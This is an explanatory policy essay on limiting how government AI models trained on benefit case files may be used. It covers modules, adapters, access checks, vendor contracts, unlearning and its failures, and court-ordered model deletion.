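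While a module is in place, it can leak its training data, as any other model can. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and made ten attempts to recover the rest. They counted a document as extracted if an attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on them and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the mathematics collection. Shi and colleagues expect the other modules to leak less, because the mathematics module was trained for three passes over its data and the others for one.

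An agency's module might leak more, because the agency would probably make several passes over a smaller collection. Each FlexOlmo module has about 4.3 billion weights. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, one module could hold

4,300,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 7,700 bits

for each of two million case files, or nearly a kilobyte. Shi and colleagues recommend training a module with differential privacy if its data are sensitive.

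Adapters are a smaller version of the same idea. An agency could train an adapter that helps a public model draft decision letters, and let only the claims office load it. Deleting the adapter restores the public model exactly. An adapter with 20 million weights is less than a hundredth the size of a FlexOlmo module, so it can store far less about each claimant. But anyone who has both the adapter and the public model can add the adapter's weights to the model's, which leaves no separate file to delete. Similarly, anyone who has all of FlexOlmo's weights can switch a module back on. Modules and adapters therefore work as purpose limits only while the agency, or someone it trusts, hosts the model.

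Modules also separate records by source, but the law usually restricts how records from a given source may be used. So the agency would need a list of the modules each task may use. For example, it could turn the disability module on for decision letters and off for fraud investigations, and turn on a module trained on confidential survey answers only for statistics.

### Looking records up with a permission check

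If the agency connects the model to its case database instead of training on the files, software can check the purpose of each look-up. Suppose a clerk asks for a draft of Ortiz's decision letter. The software checks that the clerk is assigned to the claim and that drafting letters is a permitted use of the file before it passes the earnings figure to the model. If an investigator asks about the same file for another purpose, the software withholds the figure, so the model cannot reveal it.

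The Office of Congresswoman Trahan recommends a similar system, called purpose-based access control, for government databases in general. Officials would apply for access to a purpose instead of a whole dataset. Each purpose would match one in a statute and give access only to the data needed for it. Access would end if the statutory purpose expired. An audit log would record who had access to each purpose, why, and what they did with the data. Estonia already runs part of such a system. Every request that one government computer sends another over its data exchange needs a legal basis, which anyone can look up in a public catalogue.

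This control is the best suited to a task like Ortiz's letter, which depends on exact facts. The agency has to put the check in the database software, because a model that has already received the whole file may reveal it despite an instruction not to. The system cannot detect a clerk's lie about the purpose or track the letter after someone copies it. It also protects nothing if the agency has fine-tuned the model on the same files.

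### Contracts with vendors

When a company supplies the model, the agency has to rely heavily on its contract. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to use AI contracts that permanently forbid vendors to train publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. This should keep Ortiz's file out of a commercial chatbot. But the agency can consent without asking Ortiz, and the ban doesn't prevent a vendor from training a custom model for the agency to use for any purpose.

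*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) explains that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a standard contract clause under the memorandum. The March 2026 draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's own policies. A company that had sold the agency a model for drafting letters could not have objected when officials used it to rank people for investigation. The word "lawful" would have kept the census law's limits in place but offered little protection where the law is unclear.

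GSA removed both terms in June and limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. The June draft also prohibited using government data for model training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. Inside Government Contracts reports that GSA announced the final version on 28 September and that it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes made since June and mentions neither a return of the "any lawful" licence nor an end to the training ban, so both June terms probably survive. The clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's usual procurement rules, and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

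GSA's final AI contract clause requires vendors to report a material violation within 72 hours and overrides their standard terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. Will reports that the duties now pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this limit, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

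Purpose limitation rests on much the same principle, but the clause does not cover every later use of the data. It covers subcontractors but not a customer who later buys a model derived from the data. It also generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, which could leave a gap if an agency hires a company to process claims and the company runs the case files through its own model.

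The larger weakness is that a contract binds only the people who sign it, and they can change it. An agency whose contract limits the model to drafting decision letters could later negotiate an amendment to use it for investigating fraud. The contract therefore controls the vendor much better than the agency, and Ortiz has no say in either case.

When one department lends a model to another, it can attach a licence that permits only certain uses, forbids further training and requires the borrower to delete the model on request. Foresight's data sharing agreement had similar terms. But departments of the same government seldom sue each other, and a licence gives the lender no control over a leaked copy. Publishing the licence would at least let outsiders notice a breach.

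### Removing records from a trained model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the model without that data. To remove Ortiz's file, the agency would repeat the whole fine-tuning run on the other 1,999,999 files.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper arrangement in 2021. The agency would divide the files at random into, say, 20 groups, train a separate adapter on each group, and combine the adapters' answers. Removing Ortiz then means retraining one adapter on about 100,000 files. This saves less when more people ask. If 20 people chosen at random want their files removed, the expected number of adapters to retrain is

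20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 13

Each adapter also learns from only a twentieth of the files, so the answers may be worse.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight to reduce the error on a record. A common unlearning method adds it instead:

*w* becomes *w* + *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is now the error on the record to be removed. The developer usually alternates these steps with ordinary training on other files, to stop the model from getting worse at everything else. This is quick, but the model may only become less likely to produce the record while much of the information stays in the weights.

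In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested whether unlearned knowledge stays removed when a model's weights are rounded, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. Before rounding, models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities still had 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. After heavy rounding, they had 83%. Unlearning often changes a weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. For example, a weight that moves from 0.742 to 0.738 is 0.7 both before and after when rounded to one decimal place.

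Further training can also bring removed material back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had supposedly unlearned the *Harry Potter* books and fine-tuned it on general encyclopedia material about the series. The model then produced passages from the books word for word. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

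These results matter for a government model because another department may well fine-tune it on similar files, which could unintentionally bring back removed records. However, the experiments concerned books and facts that appear many times in training text. One person's benefit file should leave a fainter trace, which may be easier to erase. An agency that relies on approximate unlearning should round the weights, fine-tune a copy on similar files, and rerun its extraction tests. It should compare the results with those for a model retrained without the records.

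Even perfect unlearning of one file would do little to prevent a model's use for a forbidden purpose, because the model would still rank people by the patterns it learned from everyone else's files. If the agency had no right to use any of the files, the technical problem is easier. The agency can discard the fine-tuned weights and return to the public model it started from, provided it kept a copy.

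### Ordering a model destroyed

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The Center for American Progress' *A 21st Century Privacy Act*, a proposal from a left-leaning think tank, recounts early orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete data it had obtained deceptively through a Facebook app, along with "any algorithms or equations" that originated from it. In 2021 a settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures and to certify under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

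The Cambridge Analytica order is weak evidence of whether the remedy works, because the firm had announced in May 2018 that it was closing. Everalbum is a better precedent, but that case involved only one company and its own product. Neither case involved a model that other organisations had already copied and retrained.

The FTC polices businesses and cannot order a federal agency to delete a model. In Europe, the GDPR covers public authorities too, so a regulator could order one to erase a model that was trained unlawfully. The United States has no remedy as direct. Under the Privacy Act, a court can order an agency to correct a person's record or let the person see it. For nearly all other violations, including unlawful use, the Act provides only money damages.

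Even damages are hard to win, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. Ortiz would first have to show a concrete injury of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a breach of a statute is not enough. Ortiz would also have to show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, not just carelessly. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Court limited damages under the Act to financial loss, so Ortiz would recover nothing if the only harm was distress at an investigator's visit.

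Claimants have tried to get around these limits with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions when no other adequate remedy exists. District courts have sometimes accepted this approach, but when labour unions sued to keep DOGE staff out of personnel and other records, a federal appeals court lifted the order they had won. It thought the Privacy Act's own list of remedies "plausibly reflects Congress's intent to preclude suit under the APA". A claimant therefore has little prospect at present of forcing an agency to destroy a model.

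Trahan's office proposes that Congress let courts stop unlawful processing, order the deletion of data and models, and award damages for emotional and reputational harm. The plan would also abolish the exceptions for routine use and for employees who need a record for their duties. An agency would probably rely on these exceptions to justify training. The office presents the plan as a starting point for debate in the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

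Under the Center for American Progress's proposal, agencies and vendors would have to delete data they had collected, shared or used unlawfully, and destroy models built from them. If an agency collected data lawfully but later misused them, the deletion would apply to the system where the misuse took place, so the claims office would presumably keep the file it needs to pay Ortiz. If destroying a model would seriously disrupt an essential service, the agency could get a delay of up to 90 days, which it could extend once, for the same length of time, with a federal judge's approval. A model would be exempt if the unlawful data were incidental and made no material difference.

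The proposal is weakest on the central case of purpose limitation, in which an agency trains a model for a forbidden purpose on files it collected lawfully. Its list of models to be destroyed includes those trained on data that an agency *collected* or *shared* unlawfully. The model in the central case is covered only by a third category, models used to produce outputs or decisions from unlawfully used data. The proposal's general principles clearly aim to cover such a model, so Congress would only need to add the word "used" to the first category.

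The exception for incidental data could also exempt much of what the rule is meant to cover. A developer can nearly always show that one person's file made no material difference to a large model, and with differential privacy it can prove something close to that, so the test would have to consider all the unlawfully used files together. The Center for American Progress leaves open what evidence should trigger an order and how agencies should track where training data came from, and an order would be hard to enforce without answers to both.

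### A court order after the model has spread

Suppose Ortiz's agency fine-tunes a public model on its two million disability files to make model A. The agency gives a copy to the fraud department, which trains it further on 30,000 closed investigations to make model B. It gives another copy to a vendor, which trains it further on benefit manuals and sells the result, model C, to five state governments. One of the states uses model C's answers to train a small model, model D.

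Two years later, a court finds that the agency had no right to train on the files. Suppose also that Congress has by then given courts the power to order deletion.

| Model | How the files affected it | What a full remedy would require | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained on them | Delete the weights and backups, and return to the public model | Training log, saved public model |
| B | Started from A's weights | Delete it, and retrain the public model on the investigations | Where B came from, and the 30,000 investigation files |
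| C | Started from A's weights | The same, plus recall from five states | The vendor's training log and list of customers |
| D | Trained on C's answers | Perhaps deletion, if the court thinks the link is close enough | The answers used in training |

Retraining B and C is affordable because each needs only a modest second round of training. Finding every copy is harder. An American court order normally binds the parties, their agents and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would bind the agency and probably the fraud department. It would bind the vendor if the vendor was a party or an agent, but it might not bind the five states, which bought a product in good faith.

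Contracts could fill that gap, but only if the agency's agreement with the vendor already required deletion on request and required the vendor to put the same term in its contracts with customers. GSA's clause would not do this by itself, because it passes duties down to subcontractors, not customers. Cost could also be an obstacle. If the government ends a contract for cause, the clause caps what the vendor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the agency would have to pay any cost above $500,000.

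Secure hosting would have made the case much simpler. If the agency had limited the fraud department and the vendor to sending queries to A, it could have shut down that one model on the day of the judgment. Models B and C would not exist in their current form. The vendor might still have trained a model on A's answers, but the agency could have checked the query log to see whether the vendor had collected enough of them to do so.

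If the agency had trained an adapter on the disability files, it could delete the adapter and keep the public model. This would not remove the files' influence from B if the fraud department had continued training the same adapter. Some influence would remain even if the department had added a second adapter of its own, because that adapter would have learned to correct A's errors. FlexOlmo avoids this problem by training each module alongside only the public model. The judgment would not require deleting a fraud module built that way, so the host would remove only the disability module.

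If the agency had only looked up files in its database, it would have nothing to remove from a model's weights. The court could order the agency to end the fraud department's access, and the log would list every file the department had opened.

Approximate unlearning would be a poor way to comply with this judgment. The court's finding covers all two million files, and the vendor would have to show that nothing from them would reappear in the model's outputs after the next round of fine-tuning. The states might prefer unlearning because they could keep using C while the vendor carried it out, but retraining from the public model is safer and probably not much more expensive.

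All of this depends on a register that the agency started when it first trained A. Each entry would need to record a digital fingerprint of the weights, the version they started from, the training files, everyone who received a copy, and the terms they accepted. A single step of further training changes the fingerprint completely, so only the record of the starting version connects B and C to A. Recipients would have to add entries for the models they made. For a copy that nobody registered, an investigator would have to rely on markers or tests of the whole file.

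The court would also have to address how people had already used the models. The Center for American Progress would require agencies to remove outputs and decisions that came from unlawful data. Model B helped investigators choose Ortiz and Ortiz's neighbour. To find those cases, the fraud department would need a log linking each score to the investigation it prompted. Without one, the department could delete every copy of B and still be investigating the neighbour because of B's score.
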